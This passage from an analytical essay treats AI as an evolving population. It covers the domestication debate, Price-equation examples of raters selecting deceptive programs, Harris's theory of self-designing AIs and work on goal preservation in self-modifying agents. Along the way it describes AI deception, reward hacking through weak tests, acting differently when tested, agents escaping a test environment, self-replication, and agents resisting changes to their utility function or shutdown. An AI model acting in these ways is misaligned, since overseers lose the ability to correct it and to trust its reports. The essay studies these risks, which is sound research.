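A second dispute is about intelligence. Animal breeders selected for traits like fur colour or the taste of milk, which had little effect on who was in charge. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry expect people to select AI for cognitive ability, the advantage that lets humans control other species. Boudry points to chess programs, which far surpass the best human players and are no harder to control than they were decades ago. This shows that skill alone doesn't bring a desire to dominate. But a chess program can act only on a board, so we can learn little from it about controlling an agent that writes software and uses the internet. Domestication doesn't provide a closer precedent either, since nobody has bred an animal more intelligent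 than people, as The NESS (2026), the blog of a skeptics' society, observes.

The two sides also disagree about deceit. Müller and colleagues think that deceit, whether evolved or trained, gives an AI leverage over people and could help it gain further abilities, including replication. Boudry replies that language models only appear to deceive, because they imitate the people whose writing they learned from. He argues that deception in biology serves the deceiver's survival or reproduction, whereas fooling people has no effect on a deployed model's future copies.

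That may be true of a chatbot whose weights and instructions stay fixed, but it is false of the coding assistant, because a version that conceals failing tests can get better ratings and leave more copies. Boudry also notes in his earlier essay that AI companies respond to apparent deception by retraining, which lowers the fitness of deception. Retraining can only reduce the deception that somebody detects.

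### Who controls the copying

The disagreement is partly about words. When a developer publishes a model's weights, hobbyists, companies and criminals can all copy and modify the model. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry compare this to ecology. Boudry quotes their comparison but calls the process breeding by many people, and says that crops and dogs developed in the same way, through thousands of uncoordinated and often unconscious choices. Both sides agree that people make the copies and that no central authority chooses among them.

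Boudry argues that varied preferences should make AI less likely to converge on a single selfish type. The argument holds when preferences differ, but not when most users share one, such as a liking for flattery. The harm may begin with human wishes, as Boudry insists, but that doesn't mean the people who wrote the founder program intended it.

Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025) write in *A universally applicable definition for domestication* that none of the many existing definitions consistently separates domestic populations from others, and that domestic species have emerged from a range of relationships, not only human control. Boudry himself counts house cats as only partly domesticated because most roam freely.

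A more useful question, and partly a factual one, is how much copying happens without a person's decision and whether anyone could stop it. *Evolvable AI* treats the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that rewrites coding agents and tests the results, as a step towards the ecosystem scenario. Boudry objects that its designers chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents produce offspring. He is right about control of copying, because the agents do not reproduce by themselves outside the experiment. But the designers have no direct control over anything the tests don't measure.

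Müller and colleagues give more direct evidence in their reply, citing reports of AI systems copying themselves without explicit instruction and of models exploiting weaknesses in other computers to make unauthorised copies. They acknowledge that evolution did not cause this behaviour, but say it makes a transition to the ecosystem scenario possible. A reader of *What Does AI Want?* raised the incident of July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke out of a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Such incidents count against Boudry's description of current AI as fully domesticated. But a break-out or a single copy is not a lineage, which would require copies to survive removal, vary, and pass on their differences.

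Boudry thinks some systems will probably escape human control and go feral eventually, either by accident or because somebody releases them on purpose. The factual dispute is therefore mainly about how soon this will happen and how much damage it would do.

### If some systems escaped

Boudry expects a long arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with tame AIs helping to hunt the feral ones. He adds that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry fear a worse outcome. They argue that AI systems and people need some of the same resources, so an efficient self-replicator would sooner or later divert resources that people need to survive.

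Parasites spare their hosts partly because a population that destroys its hosts has nowhere left to live. The same limit would apply to a program on servers that people power and repair, but not to the fully autonomous AI that Ellen describes. Boudry himself mentions another exception, human hunters, who drove several large animal species to extinction. He expects feral AIs to face stronger opposition because they would also have to compete with tame AIs.

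Escaped systems would also keep some traits from their past. A commenter on Boudry's essay pointed out that feral dogs, unlike wolves, still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than to bite them. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of feral animals and plants, adds that domestication can make an organism worse at surviving in the wild, although some populations overcome this. A feral AI might therefore start out tame and poorly suited to independence, and selection could then remove either trait.

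Biology has precedents for nearly every position in this debate. Bacteria evolve resistance, cuckoos deceive, dogs became tame, and arms races often continue without a winner. Each case shows that a mechanism can work under some conditions, so it could also work in software. The strength and speed of the drift depend on how strongly deceit affects whether an AI is copied, how reliably its successors inherit the habit, and how many rounds of selection pass before someone intervenes. Researchers would have to measure these quantities in software because they can't be inferred from the biological cases.

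Without such numbers, Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty about serious or irreversible harm does not justify delaying cost-effective prevention. Boudry objects that caution can also cause harm, such as the deaths from fossil fuels that countries burned because they feared nuclear power. He nevertheless supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. The remaining policy dispute is about everything short of such a release, including published weights, which absolute central control would presumably have to cover.

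Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful, but think regulators need measurable thresholds before they can apply it. An assessor would check whether a system can create new instances of itself, whether changes to its prompts, memories or tools persist, and whether it can produce variants. They would also identify the pressures that select among those variants and the outside resources the system can reach, such as browsers, cloud servers or robots. Rana and Singh would require records of each lineage and ban systems from acquiring cloud computing or deploying themselves without supervision.

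The coding assistant already has lasting changes, a supply of variants and customers who select among them. It can't start new copies of itself, and its access to the outside world is limited. If the company let it rent servers and launch its own successors, it would have all five properties without becoming any more intelligent.

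## A mathematical model of programs that design their successors

Given assumed values for how much deceit helps a program spread and how reliably its successors inherit the habit, mathematics can show where a population of programs ends up. Neither biology nor mathematics can supply those values. The Price equation, which divides the change in a trait into two parts, covers one generation at a time. For longer periods, Kenneth Harris's *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) models programs that write their own successors while people decide how much computing each program gets.

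### Where the Price equation comes from

*Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) derives the equation from definitions and a little algebra, without any assumptions about biology. Suppose a population consists of several versions of a program. Each version has a share q of the population and a value z for some trait, such as how often it gives in to customers. The population's average, z̄, is the sum of each version's z multiplied by its q.

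The relative fitness of a version, w, is the share of the next generation that descends from it, divided by its share of the current generation. If a version makes up 10% of the population and its successors make up 12% of the next generation, its w is 1.2. Because the shares add up to 100% in both generations, the average of w across the population is 1. A version's successors may differ from it, so let their average trait value be z + Δz.

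The new average is then the sum of q × w × (z + Δz) over all versions. Subtracting the old average leaves:

Δz̄ = (sum of q w z − sum of q z) + sum of q w Δz

The part in brackets is the average of w × z minus the average of z. Since the average of w is 1, this equals the average of w × z minus the product of the two separate averages, which is the definition of the covariance of w and z. The last part is the average of w × Δz. So:

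Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

In the earlier form of the equation, w was the number of copies, so each term was divided by the average, w̄. This form uses relative shares, which are already normalized, so it doesn't need that division.

Gardner calls the first term selection and the second transmission. In a self-modifying program, as before, selection corresponds to external selection and transmission mainly to internal computation. Transmission also includes any other change that does not come from some versions becoming more common, such as an engineer's edit to a successor before its release.

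Luck can also produce a covariance, as in random drift. To exclude this effect, Gardner replaces the number of successors a version actually had with its expected number.

### A worked example

The trait can also be something a program either has or lacks. If z is 1 for programs with the trait and 0 for the rest, the average of z is the share of programs that have it. *Studying Language Change Using Price Equation and Pólya-urn Dynamics* also notes this special case.

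Suppose that half the programs in a population are deceptive, which means they give whoever rates them a false impression of their work. Deceptive programs have a fitness of 1.2, and the rest have 1.0. Deceptive programs write deceptive successors 90% of the time, because a rewrite sometimes accidentally removes the deception. The others write deceptive successors 2% of the time.

Suppose a population has 100 deceptive programs and 100 others. The deceptive ones leave 120 successors and the others leave 100, so 120 of the 220 successors, or 54.5%, have a deceptive parent. Selection has added 4.5 percentage points. But only 108 of those 120 are deceptive themselves, together with 2 of the other 100. Transmission has therefore removed the 4.5 points, leaving 110 deceptive programs out of 220, or 50%.

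Anyone who tracked only the share of deceptive programs would see no drift, although raters reward deceit in every generation. The population would also move toward this balance from other starting shares. If it began with no deceptive programs, the share would be 2% after one generation and about 40% after twenty.

Most of the early rise in the share of deceptive programs comes from honest programs writing deceptive successors. When 1% of programs are deceptive, selection adds 0.2 points in a generation, while transmission adds about 1.9, because many honest programs each have a small chance of writing a deceptive successor. Selection adds little at this stage because, as Gardner shows, the selection term equals the trait's effect on fitness multiplied by the trait's variance, and the variance is very low when almost every program is honest. Selection becomes important later, when it keeps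 the share of deceptive programs far above the level that rewriting alone would sustain.

Changing the assumptions one or two at a time shows which remedies would work:

| Change to the example | Share after one generation, starting at 50% | Share in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| Deceptive programs always write deceptive successors | 55.5% | 100% |
| Deception no longer raises fitness | 46% | 16.7% |
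| Honest programs never write deceptive successors | 49.1% | 40% |
| Deception no longer raises fitness, and honest programs never write deceptive successors | 45% | 0% |

If deceptive programs always write deceptive successors, nothing offsets selection. The share of deceptive programs rises by 5.5 percentage points in one generation. Selection accounts for 4.5 of those points, and the other 1 comes from honest programs that write deceptive successors.

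If raters instead stop rewarding deception and inheritance stays the same, the share of deceptive programs falls, but only to one sixth. At that point honest programs are five times as numerous as deceptive ones, so the 2% of honest programs whose successors become deceptive balance the 10% of deceptive programs whose successors become honest. A population that started with no deception would therefore lose only two thirds of the deception it had gained. The share takes between five and six generations to fall half the distance to one sixth. If inheritance were perfect, removing the reward would not reverse the drift at all.

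Preventing honest programs from writing deceptive successors doesn't eliminate deception by itself either. Each deceptive program leaves an average of 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08 deceptive successors, while each honest program leaves 1.0 honest successors. Deception would die out under this remedy only if fewer than about 83% of a deceptive program's successors inherited it. A company trying to eliminate deception would do best to work on both the ratings and the rewriting.

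### Why a trend doesn't reveal its cause

In genetics, biologists can often ignore the transmission term. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* (Nettle, 2020) explains that cells copy DNA regardless of what it encodes, and that mutations do not favour what an organism needs. A lasting trend in a trait is therefore good evidence of selection. Nettle argues that culture is different because people change what they learn in consistent directions.

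Nettle illustrates this with simulated populations of 1,000 singers over 20 generations, in which each new singer learns from five singers in the previous generation. In the first simulation, singers with simpler, more predictable songs attract more learners. In the second, learners choose their teachers at random, but they forget details and fill the gaps with something more obvious. In the third, singers of complicated songs have more prestige and attract more learners, but the learners simplify the songs by more than this selection can offset. The songs become simpler in all three, and the graphs of average complexity look almost identical, even though selection favored complicated songs throughout the third.

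A language model that rewrites its own instructions may be more like Nettle's singers than like DNA, because any bias it has toward certain phrasings or methods will enter every rewrite. The coding assistant could become more flattering over a year even while its customers tried to discourage flattery. To find out whether this had happened, the company would need to know which version wrote each successor, how the two differed, and how many copies each version received.

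Even with these records, the size of each effect depends on how the analyst divides the total. *A generalised approach to the study and understanding of adaptive evolution* uses a form of the equation that relates fitness to the trait of the offspring instead of the parents. In the worked example, this means counting the rewriting first. If every program left the same number of successors, rewriting alone would reduce the deceptive share from 50% to 46%, and the unequal numbers of successors would then add the four points back. Both divisions are correct, but a company comparing two systems would have to use the same one for both, or it might mistake a difference in how the total was divided for a difference in selection.

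### From one generation to many

The trait in the Price equation can be fitness. The selection term is then the variance of fitness divided by average fitness, which can't be negative. So if successors are always as fit as their parents, average fitness can't fall. Ronald Fisher proved a version of this, called the fundamental theorem of natural selection, in 1930. The theorem doesn't apply when inheritance is imperfect. In the worked example, selection raises average fitness from 1.100 to 1.109 in each generation, and transmission brings it back to 1.100.

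In living things, mutations usually make small changes, and another mutation can reverse them. Biologists can therefore often calculate the stable mix of types that a population tends towards, though the fittest type may not dominate if most of its offspring are much less fit. Harris argues that self-designing AI needs a different model because a program might write a successor that has almost nothing in common with it.

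Harris represents the possibilities as an infinite tree. The founder is at the root, the successors it might write are on the first branches, their possible successors are on the next ones, and so on. He assumes that no program appears twice, which is a reasonable approximation because there are so many possible programs. He calculates that the number of different programs that fit in one terabyte of memory has about 2.4 trillion digits.

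What happens on the tree depends on each program's probabilities of writing its possible successors and on its fitness. Harris treats the probabilities as mechanical facts about the program, which people can discover by running it but cannot choose. Fitness is the amount of computing that people allocate to a program's descendants. They might base this on how well the program performs some other job, or on their own judgement after talking to it or testing the successors it has written. In the terms of the Price equation, the programs determine transmission and people determine selection.

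Fitness need not rise under these conditions. Suppose each program, starting with the founder, can write only one possible successor, which is half as fit as the program that wrote it. Fitness then falls towards zero, whatever people prefer. They can reduce the computing they give this lineage, but they have no better program to run instead. Fitness also falls on a tree with many branches if every branch gets steadily worse.

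Harris acknowledges that it seems odd for an intelligent program to write successors less capable than itself, but notes that a lineage might have to pass through weaker designs to reach a much stronger one. A model that ruled out any decline would exclude those paths.

### The lineage exponent

A program's own fitness is therefore a poor guide to how its lineage will do. Harris measures long-term success by the lineage exponent, his term for a lineage's long-run average growth factor per generation. If a lineage starts from one unit of a program and Z is the total amount of descendants after t generations, the lineage exponent is the value that Z^(1/t) approaches as t becomes very large.

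The relevant average is a geometric mean, because growth multiplies from one generation to the next. If a lineage's average fitness alternates between 2 and 0.5, it doubles and then halves, so it returns to its original size and its exponent is 1. A lineage with a constant fitness of 1.1 will eventually overtake it, even though the ordinary average of 2 and 0.5 is 1.25. For some lineages the geometric mean never settles on one value, so Harris also defines an upper and a lower exponent, which mark the range within which it keeps varying.

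Suppose one version of the coding assistant gets three times the usual computing because customers love it, but all its successors have a fitness of 0.9. A less popular version has a fitness of 1.0, and all its successors have a fitness of 1.1. The first lineage is larger for six generations, and the second is larger from the seventh on. The lineage exponents are 0.9 and 1.1, so given enough time the second lineage would make up almost the whole population.

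In the worked example, a deceptive program has higher immediate fitness than an honest one, but both have the same lineage exponent. Each will have descendants of both kinds, and after enough generations both lineages contain the same mixture and grow by a factor of 1.1 each generation. Deception therefore gives no lasting advantage in growth rate to a lineage that keeps losing and regaining it.

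Harris proves that the exponent can fall from a program to its descendants but never rise, because a program's exponent already reflects the best that any branch below it can achieve. In his example, the founder has a fitness of 1 and each program has two equally likely successors, one fitter and one less fit. The first step changes fitness by a half, the next by a quarter, then by an eighth, and so on. A lineage that always takes the fitter branch approaches a fitness of 2, while one that takes the less fit branch at the first step can never get above 1, even if it takes the fitter branch every time after that. The descendants of any program that has taken the less fit branch even once eventually become a negligible share of the population.

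This elimination may take a very long time. Each generation, the ratio of two lineages' sizes is multiplied by the ratio of their growth factors. If one lineage grows by a factor of 1.10 per generation and the other by 1.09, the better one needs about a thousand generations to go from 1% of the two combined to 99%. For an assistant that revises itself every night, that is almost three years. During that time, its makers may change what they reward, or the inferior lineage may do a good deal of harm.

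### What a locked copy achieves

Harris looks for conditions that would prevent fitness from declining. The weaker of his two conditions is that every program has at least a fixed probability η of writing a successor no less fit than itself. This ensures that the population's long-run growth factor is at least η times the highest fitness that any program on the tree can reach or approach. But if η is 5% and the highest fitness is 2, the guaranteed growth factor is only 0.1. Average fitness may also rise and fall forever.

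The stronger condition is that every program has a probability of at least η of writing a locked copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and writes only further locked copies, so it stops modifying itself. Harris also assumes that no program's fitness can exceed some finite maximum. Under these two conditions, he proves that average fitness converges to the highest reachable value and that nearly all running programs eventually have a fitness close to it.

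The proof divides the population into two groups and compares how fast each can grow. Suppose the highest reachable fitness is 2, η is 5%, and we choose a threshold just below the maximum, say 1.95. The first group contains every locked copy with a fitness above 1.95, and the second contains all other programs.

Descendants of programs in the first group always stay in it, because a locked copy's successors are all locked copies with the same fitness. Since the maximum fitness is 2, some program on the tree has a fitness above 1.95, say 1.96. Once that program writes a locked copy, the copy's descendants multiply by 1.96 each generation.

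The second group grows more slowly than the first. Its ordinary programs and weak locked copies have a fitness of 1.95 or less, so they can't make the group grow by more than a factor of 1.95. The group may also contain some unlocked programs with a fitness above 1.95, but at least 5% of what those programs write consists of locked copies, which go into the first group. Even a program with a fitness of 2 therefore adds at most 95% of 2, or 1.9, to the second group.

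So the second group grows by a factor of at most 1.95 per generation while part of the first grows by a factor of 1.96, and the second group's share must shrink towards zero. The same argument works for any threshold between 1.9 and 2, so nearly all programs must end up arbitrarily close to the maximum.

The proof does not establish how long any of this takes. In the example, a line of locked copies that began as one millionth of the population might need up to about 2,700 generations to equal the second group in size, because its fitness of 1.96 is only slightly higher than 1.95. Before that, some lineage has to produce the program with a fitness of 1.96, and the theorem sets no limit on how long that might take.

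The proof also implies that locked copies eventually make up almost the whole population. Fitness stays high mainly because nearly every running program has stopped redesigning itself. A small and shrinking share may keep producing slightly better designs, which can then replace the older locked copies. A cautious company might work similarly, with most customers using a frozen version and a few trying experimental ones. But an archived version is a locked copy in Harris's sense only if it continues to run and receive its share of computing.

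A locked copy must keep its fitness as well as its code, and its fitness depends on the outside world. If customers' needs change, a frozen coding assistant will become less useful, and the company will presumably give it less computing. Harris's theorem does not cover such cases because every locked copy in the model remains exactly as fit as the original.

The limit on fitness is necessary too. If fitness can rise without end, a new program may be so much fitter than its predecessors that its offspring outnumber all earlier programs, including the locked copies. Suppose 5% of its successors are locked copies, 1% lead to still fitter designs and the other 94% don't work. Almost 94% of the next generation will then be failures. If the 1% produces another such leap, the same thing happens again. Average fitness keeps reaching new highs because the few good programs are extremely fit, but most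 of the programs running at a given time may be useless. Harris doesn't know whether average fitness without the limit must eventually stay high or can repeatedly fall back.

### Why high fitness does not make programs safe

The theorem holds whether or not the fittest programs are good for people. Harris therefore adds a measure of utility, the benefit or harm that each program brings, and allows it to vary among programs of the same fitness. He proves that if average utility at each level of fitness is bounded and changes smoothly with fitness, the population's expected utility converges to the average among programs of the highest fitness, which could be very good or very bad. If the fittest programs have learned to please raters without doing the work, the population will converge on those programs.

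Harris then considers what happens if people can't tell usefulness from deception. Suppose a program's fitness is the sum of what it earns by being useful, at most 1.0, and what it earns by deceiving its evaluators, at most 0.2. If programs can come close to both limits at once, the highest reachable fitness is 1.2. If the deceptive part kept averaging 0.1, average fitness could not exceed 1.1. But under his conditions it must approach 1.2, so evolution makes the programs both as useful and as deceptive as possible.

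Locked copies make this worse than in the worked example, because locking preserves any fault that people reward along with the good designs. In that example, rewriting removed as much deception as selection added, so the deceptive share stayed at 50%. Suppose instead that 5% of every program's successors are locked copies and the rest follow the original pattern. Locked deceptive programs grow by a factor of 1.2 each generation and stay deceptive. The deceptive share of the population would be about 80% after twenty generations and 98% after forty.

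The result assumes that a program can have the greatest usefulness and the greatest deceptiveness at once, which Harris says does not follow from the separate limits. In practice, deception might take effort away from useful work. In that case, the program with the highest total of usefulness and deception would win. A program that scored 0.9 for usefulness and 0.2 for deception would beat one that scored 1.0 and 0.05, so people would get more deception and less useful work. But honest programs would have the advantage if deception reduced usefulness by more than it raised ratings, which experiments would have to test.

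Rare catastrophes are a separate danger, because Harris's theorem is about shares of the population. Suppose that one program in a million causes a loss of ten million units and each of the others produces one unit of benefit. All but a millionth of the population is doing well, but the overall result is a loss of about nine million units. Harris gives an extreme version in which any program with a fitness of zero causes infinite harm. Expected utility can then be infinitely bad even as the share of such programs falls towards zero.

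The number of dangerous programs can grow even as their share of the population falls. If the population doubles each generation while the dangerous share falls by a tenth, the number of dangerous programs grows by 80% each generation. A risk that shrinks towards zero can also be almost certain to materialise eventually if it shrinks slowly. If the chance of a catastrophe were one in two in the second generation, one in three in the third and so on, it would be one in a thousand in the thousandth, but the chance of getting through all thousand generations without a catastrophe would also be one in a thousand. Ellen's test for control is a ceiling on the total chance of extinction over a period such as 500 years, which convergence in fitness doesn't provide.

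### Harris's advice and what the model leaves out

Harris provisionally recommends allocating computing in a way that keeps fitness bounded, and basing the allocation on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, rather than on human judgement of the programs. If human opinion does not affect how much a program reproduces, selection no longer favours programs that are good at deceiving people.

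He doesn't claim that this would remove every bad incentive. Programs could still engage in reward hacking, raising the measured score in a way that defeats the purpose of the measure. If the company behind the coding assistant replaced customer ratings with a count of passing tests, flattering customers would no longer help a version, but it would gain an advantage by writing tests so weak that they always pass. Customers who relied on those tests would still be misled.

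Human judgement is also hard to keep out completely. People have to choose the objective test, and when they discover that a program has cheated on it, they will usually want to repair the test or remove the program. A program that hides its cheating will then have more descendants than one that cheats openly. To prevent this, the criteria would have to be good enough for people to leave them alone, which is difficult for any task whose purpose is hard to state precisely. Objective criteria seem more promising for a program that speeds up a calculation than for one that gives medical advice.

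A cap on fitness might help against deception in a way that Harris does not discuss. In the example with two parts, suppose the company gave no program more computing than a program with a fitness of 1.0 would receive. A fully useful program could reach that cap honestly and would gain nothing by deceiving its raters. Less useful programs could still reach the cap through deception, so the cap would remove the reward for deception only among fully useful programs.

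Harris calls the model extremely simplified. The programs don't communicate, form coalitions or respond to one another. They can't change how they design successors in response to the rest of the population or to what people do, and people don't respond to what the programs do. Because the tree only branches, two lineages can never merge or borrow each other's code, although engineers already combine the weights of different models. Harris also leaves open how much of his result would hold if programs preserved only part of a good design instead of making locked copies of all of it.

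The lack of any response matters most for deception, which the model treats as a fixed property that adds a fixed amount to a program's fitness. A real deceptive program might behave well when it detected a test, which would make deception more useful to it than the model suggests. Evaluators who caught it might change their tests or cut off its whole lineage, which would make deception less useful. The model's results therefore can't show whether deceptive programs or evaluators would gain the advantage.

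The theorems apply whether people or a market allocate the computing power, or machines seize it for themselves, as long as the same conditions hold. But Harris's advice is useful only while people still decide which programs run.

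## Whether an agent would keep its goals when it can rewrite them

Harris's model takes as given which successors a program writes. A program that plans ahead could choose its successors, and it might choose ones that share its goals. If planning agents did this reliably, their own rewriting would not make their goals drift, however much the rest of their code changed.

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro gave the best-known argument that an agent would keep its goals in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He defines an agent as a system that takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal. Changing its own code is an unusually important action because it affects everything the agent does afterwards. A faster algorithm would help the agent achieve its current goal, but a slightly different goal could make it work against the current one. An agent that judges both changes by its current goal will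 therefore adopt the faster algorithm and avoid the new goal. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk, Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books. If an arsonist gave it the goal of burning them, it would destroy what it had set out to protect, so it has a reason to guard against him beforehand.

Designers may at first leave an agent's goals implicit in an algorithm. Omohundro expects such an agent to work out what its goals are and write them down, since later versions will also rewrite themselves and need to know what to preserve. He calls these tendencies drives, meaning they will appear unless designers counteract them.

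Omohundro allows three exceptions. A goal might refer to its own stored form, as when an agent wants the goal in its memory to read zero. An agent short of storage might delete parts of its goal that it never expects to use. An agent in a conflict might give itself a desire for revenge, even revenge that would harm it, and reveal this to its opponent as a deterrent. Omohundro thinks the first two are unlikely and credits the third to Carl Shulman. The third seems the most likely to matter in practice, because it could arise wherever agents bargain and can show one another their code.

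### Three ways to judge the future

Omohundro's argument assumes that an agent judges the future by its present goal and foresees what a new goal would make it do. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) expressed both assumptions mathematically in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and worked out what happens when either fails.

At each time step in the model, the agent acts on the world and chooses its next policy, a complete rule for picking actions from what has happened so far. Its goal is a utility function, which gives every step a score between 0 and 1. The agent adds up the scores it expects, multiplying each by a discount factor γ, a number below 1, once for every step of delay. A constant score of u is therefore worth u + γu + γ²u + … = u / (1 − γ).

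The three agents calculate this sum differently. A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have at that step. An ignorant agent uses its present utility function, but predicts its later actions as if its present policy would still choose them, even after it modifies itself. A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but predicts that the policy it changes into will choose its later actions.

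Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and an agent's goal is to write working software. It scores 0.6 a step, for a discounted total of 0.6 / (1 − γ) = 6. It could replace this goal with one that is always satisfied. It would then score 1 a step by the new goal, for a total of 10, but 0 by the old goal, because it would stop writing software.

| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of switching | What it does |
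|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Switches |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 0 | Keeps its goal |

Everitt and colleagues prove that a hedonistic agent can do no better than to give itself a utility function that always returns 1, since this yields 1 / (1 − γ), the most that any agent could get. They describe a chess-playing agent that sends its moves as text and finds that the interface also accepts a command to change its utility function. After using the command, the agent has nothing left to do except stop people from changing the function back. This is the worst case, and in milder ones the agent doesn't care whether anyone switches it off.

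The ignorant agent provably calculates the same value whether or not it modifies itself. It therefore has no incentive to seek or avoid self-modification, and may ruin itself by accident.

The theorem about the realistic agent is that if its first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are equally good under the original utility function. Suppose the present policy is optimal and is considering a successor that would act badly after some observation. The agent gives every possible observation at least a small probability and foresees the bad action, so adopting this successor would give a lower expected total than keeping the present policy. An optimal policy would therefore reject it. Any successor it does adopt must be optimal too, and the same reasoning applies to the next one.

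This allows harmless changes, such as a rewrite that makes the program faster without altering its behaviour. It also allows successors that would behave badly in situations the agent's own choices never lead to. Bill Hibbard had earlier shown that at least one optimal policy does not modify itself. But this is also true of the ignorant agent, which can still wreck itself. Everitt and colleagues show that none of a realistic agent's optimal policies makes a harmful change.

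The realistic agent's good performance follows almost directly from its definition, which has it maximise its original utility function. The theorem is still useful because it identifies what a designer would have to get right. Even if the designer succeeds, an agent that keeps its goal may tamper with the information it receives. A chess-playing agent, for example, might leave its utility function alone but alter the chess program to report wins it never earned.

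### Whether giving up a goal is irrational

Some philosophers doubt that rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, accept that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it, but deny that an agent makes a mistake by abandoning one. In a critic's simplified version of one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and knows that she will lose this goal unless she presses a button on the first day. She doesn't press it. On the second day she no longer wants the wall blue and leaves it unfinished, so she never neglects a goal that she has at the time.

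The critic replies that Marian makes her mistake when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall then and knowingly makes one impossible. The reply works if having a goal means wanting the wall to end up blue, whatever one comes to want later. If having a goal only means trying not to fail at whatever goal one holds at the time, Marian has made no mistake.

Another commenter expressed the difference as two sums, one that scores every future step by the agent's current goal and one that scores each step by the goal the agent will have at that step. Everitt and colleagues had already made this distinction, calling the first kind of agent realistic and the second hedonistic. Southan and his co-authors say that their argument isn't about hedonistic agents, because they claim only that an agent may abandon its goal, not that it will want to. They also accept that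 an AI might preserve its goals for reasons other than instrumental rationality. Predicting drift therefore depends less on which agent counts as rational than on which one developers will build, and a definition of rationality can't settle that. The commenter guesses that they will build agents that judge by their current goal, since people are roughly like that and nobody has a good plan for making very useful AI that isn't.

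### Agents that make small mistakes

The theorem about realistic agents also requires them to choose perfectly, which no real system does. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) examines realistic agents that fall slightly short in one of four ways: they choose imperfectly, have a slightly wrong utility function, hold slightly wrong beliefs about the world, or discount the future too heavily.

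The losses grow over time only if the agent chooses imperfectly. Suppose its first choice, which includes the policy that will take over, may fall short of the best available total by up to ε. A loss of δ that begins at step t counts for only γ^(t−1) × δ at the first step, so the agent may accept it whenever that product is no more than ε. The largest expected loss from step t onwards is therefore the smaller of ε / γ^(t−1) and 1 / (1 − γ), which is the entire amount that can be lost.

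With γ at 0.9, the most an agent can get is 10. If ε is 0.1, or 1% of that maximum, the possible loss is 0.1 at the first step, about 0.29 at the eleventh and the full 10 by the forty-fifth. The agent might therefore adopt a successor that will be useless from step 45 onwards, because that loss, discounted to the first step, is less than 0.1. More patient agents deteriorate more slowly. If γ is 0.99 and ε is again 1% of the maximum, the possible loss takes about 460 steps to become total.

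An agent can overlook a large loss in the same way if the loss is unlikely. In an example adapted from the paper, a successor works perfectly unless a certain event happens at the start, in which case it fails for good. If the event has a probability of 1% and the failure causes a loss of 9, the expected loss is 0.09, so an agent with an ε of 0.1 might accept this successor too.

The other three errors do not compound. If the utility function is wrong by at most ε at each step and the agent otherwise chooses perfectly, it loses at most 2ε / (1 − γ). The factor of 2 arises because the agent may both overrate a bad option and underrate a good one. With an error of 0.01 and γ at 0.9, the loss is at most 0.2 out of 10, and this limit is the same at step 1,000 as at step 1. An error of 0.01 in the probabilities the agent assigns to its next observation can cause a larger loss, up to about 1.65,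 but that limit doesn't rise either. An agent with wrong knowledge never makes a change that looks worse to it, so it keeps the slightly wrong goal it started with. If it also chooses imperfectly, its losses can grow exponentially again.

Tětek and colleagues stress that these are worst cases, that actual agents may do much better, and that nobody corrects the agent in their model. Correction could keep the loss from exceeding ε at any step if it ensured that every new version came within ε of the best total counted from that version's first step. A company could try to enforce this by testing each version against the original goal before releasing it, but the test would have to cover more than current behaviour, because the total also depends on how the version later rewrites itself.

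*SAHOO* (2026) gives a milder bound for a system that improves in cycles. The proof assumes that drift in any cycle changes by no more than a fixed multiple of the change in measured quality. These changes add up, so expected drift grows at most in proportion to the number of cycles. The paper also claims that drift grows only in proportion to the square root of the number of cycles when quality has no upward trend. This doesn't follow from the proof, which sums the size of every change, so a gain and an equal loss add together instead of cancelling. The linear bound itself fails if a rewrite can change the system's goals without changing its measured quality, which is the case that matters most for goal drift.

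### Changes the agent does not choose

Everitt and colleagues consider only changes that the agent makes itself, knowing their effects. External selection can act without any agent choosing a change, as Ellen's example of the cooling routines showed. Suppose half of a company's agents want to report their work honestly, half want good ratings, and every agent passes on its goal perfectly. If the ratings-seekers leave 1.2 successors for each one the honest agents leave, they will make up about 97% of the population after twenty generations, although no agent ever changed its goal. In the Price equation, perfect goal preservation sets the transmission term to zero but does not change the selection term.

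Goal preservation can prevent this drift only if there is no variation to select from, for example because every agent descends from one founder and never makes a mistake. It would also help if agents could foresee the selection and resist it together, but the theorems are about one agent acting alone.

A trained system may have no utility function to protect. The coding assistant's priorities come from billions of weights and a file of instructions, and neither contains a formula it could use to check a proposed rewrite. Training that nobody meant to affect its goals can also change its behaviour. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) notes that even harmless fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) can weaken a model's safety. So can the experience an agent accumulates.

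Two experiments give some idea of what language models do when they can edit statements of their own values. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) had six models repeatedly rewrite their system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation. Each of the 54 runs began with an empty prompt. Some runs assigned no goal, some told the model to make itself happier, and others told it to make itself better in whatever sense it chose. Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared in the prompts of all six models and lasted through repeated rewriting, including one run of more than 100 rounds, though the wording kept changing.

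The weights stayed the same throughout, so what looks like goal preservation may have another cause. A model trained to speak well of honesty may write about it every time, whether or not it is trying to protect the previous version's values. Stroganov also points out that the study measured the content of the prompts, not the models' behavior.

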